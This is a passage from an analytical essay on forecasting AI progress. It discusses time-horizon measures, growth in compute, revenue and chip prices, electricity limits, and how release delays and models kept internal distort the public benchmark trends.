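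These ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some workplace tasks are impossible, for instance because the person who set the task left out something essential. If a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, no model could do better than 80%, and every model's 80% time horizon would be close to zero. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison at 50% much less. Even so, Epoch AI got a similar result in October when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they couldn't yet automate Epoch.

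*AI 2027* therefore overestimated what tasks AI could do alone and, if METR is right, slightly underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Since AI that handles only short tasks can still speed up research a lot, time horizons are a poor basis for predicting when AI will take over research, and such predictions could be too early or too late.

### Money, chips and power

Any forecast that extends a trend also assumes that the inputs behind that trend will keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic taking a larger share of the market, which can't go on indefinitely.

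Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of capacity will nearly double each year. If that share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in about seven years.

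Competition for chips also raises prices. Renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour in spring 2026, up 30% in four months. Compute had previously become about 30% cheaper every year.

Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. RL spends most of its compute on generating answers, and automated AI researchers are agents, so a forecast that counts only raw operations may underestimate how much RL a company can do and how many automated researchers it can run.

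Electricity supply is a more local limit. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so forecasts depend heavily on how quickly American data centres can get electricity and planning permission, which extra chips can't replace.

### Models the public can't use

Public trends are measured by when models are released, not when companies finish them. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year, and at the start of the year it releases them one month after they are ready. If safety testing raises the delay to four months by the end of the year, the public sees only nine months of progress in twelve, or 10.5 points. The trend appears to slow by a quarter, although the company's models are improving as fast as before. If the delay then stays at four months, the public trend returns to 14 points a year.

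Keeping a model internal has a larger effect. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, and it doesn't appear in Epoch's record of the best public scores. METR added an early version to its time horizon estimates in May, but outside evaluators can measure an unreleased model only if the company gives them access.

A model that a company keeps for internal use earns nothing from customers, so it does less to pay for the next round of chips, but it can still do research. If companies hold back their best models, progress on public benchmarks could appear to slow while the feedback loop inside the companies gets stronger.
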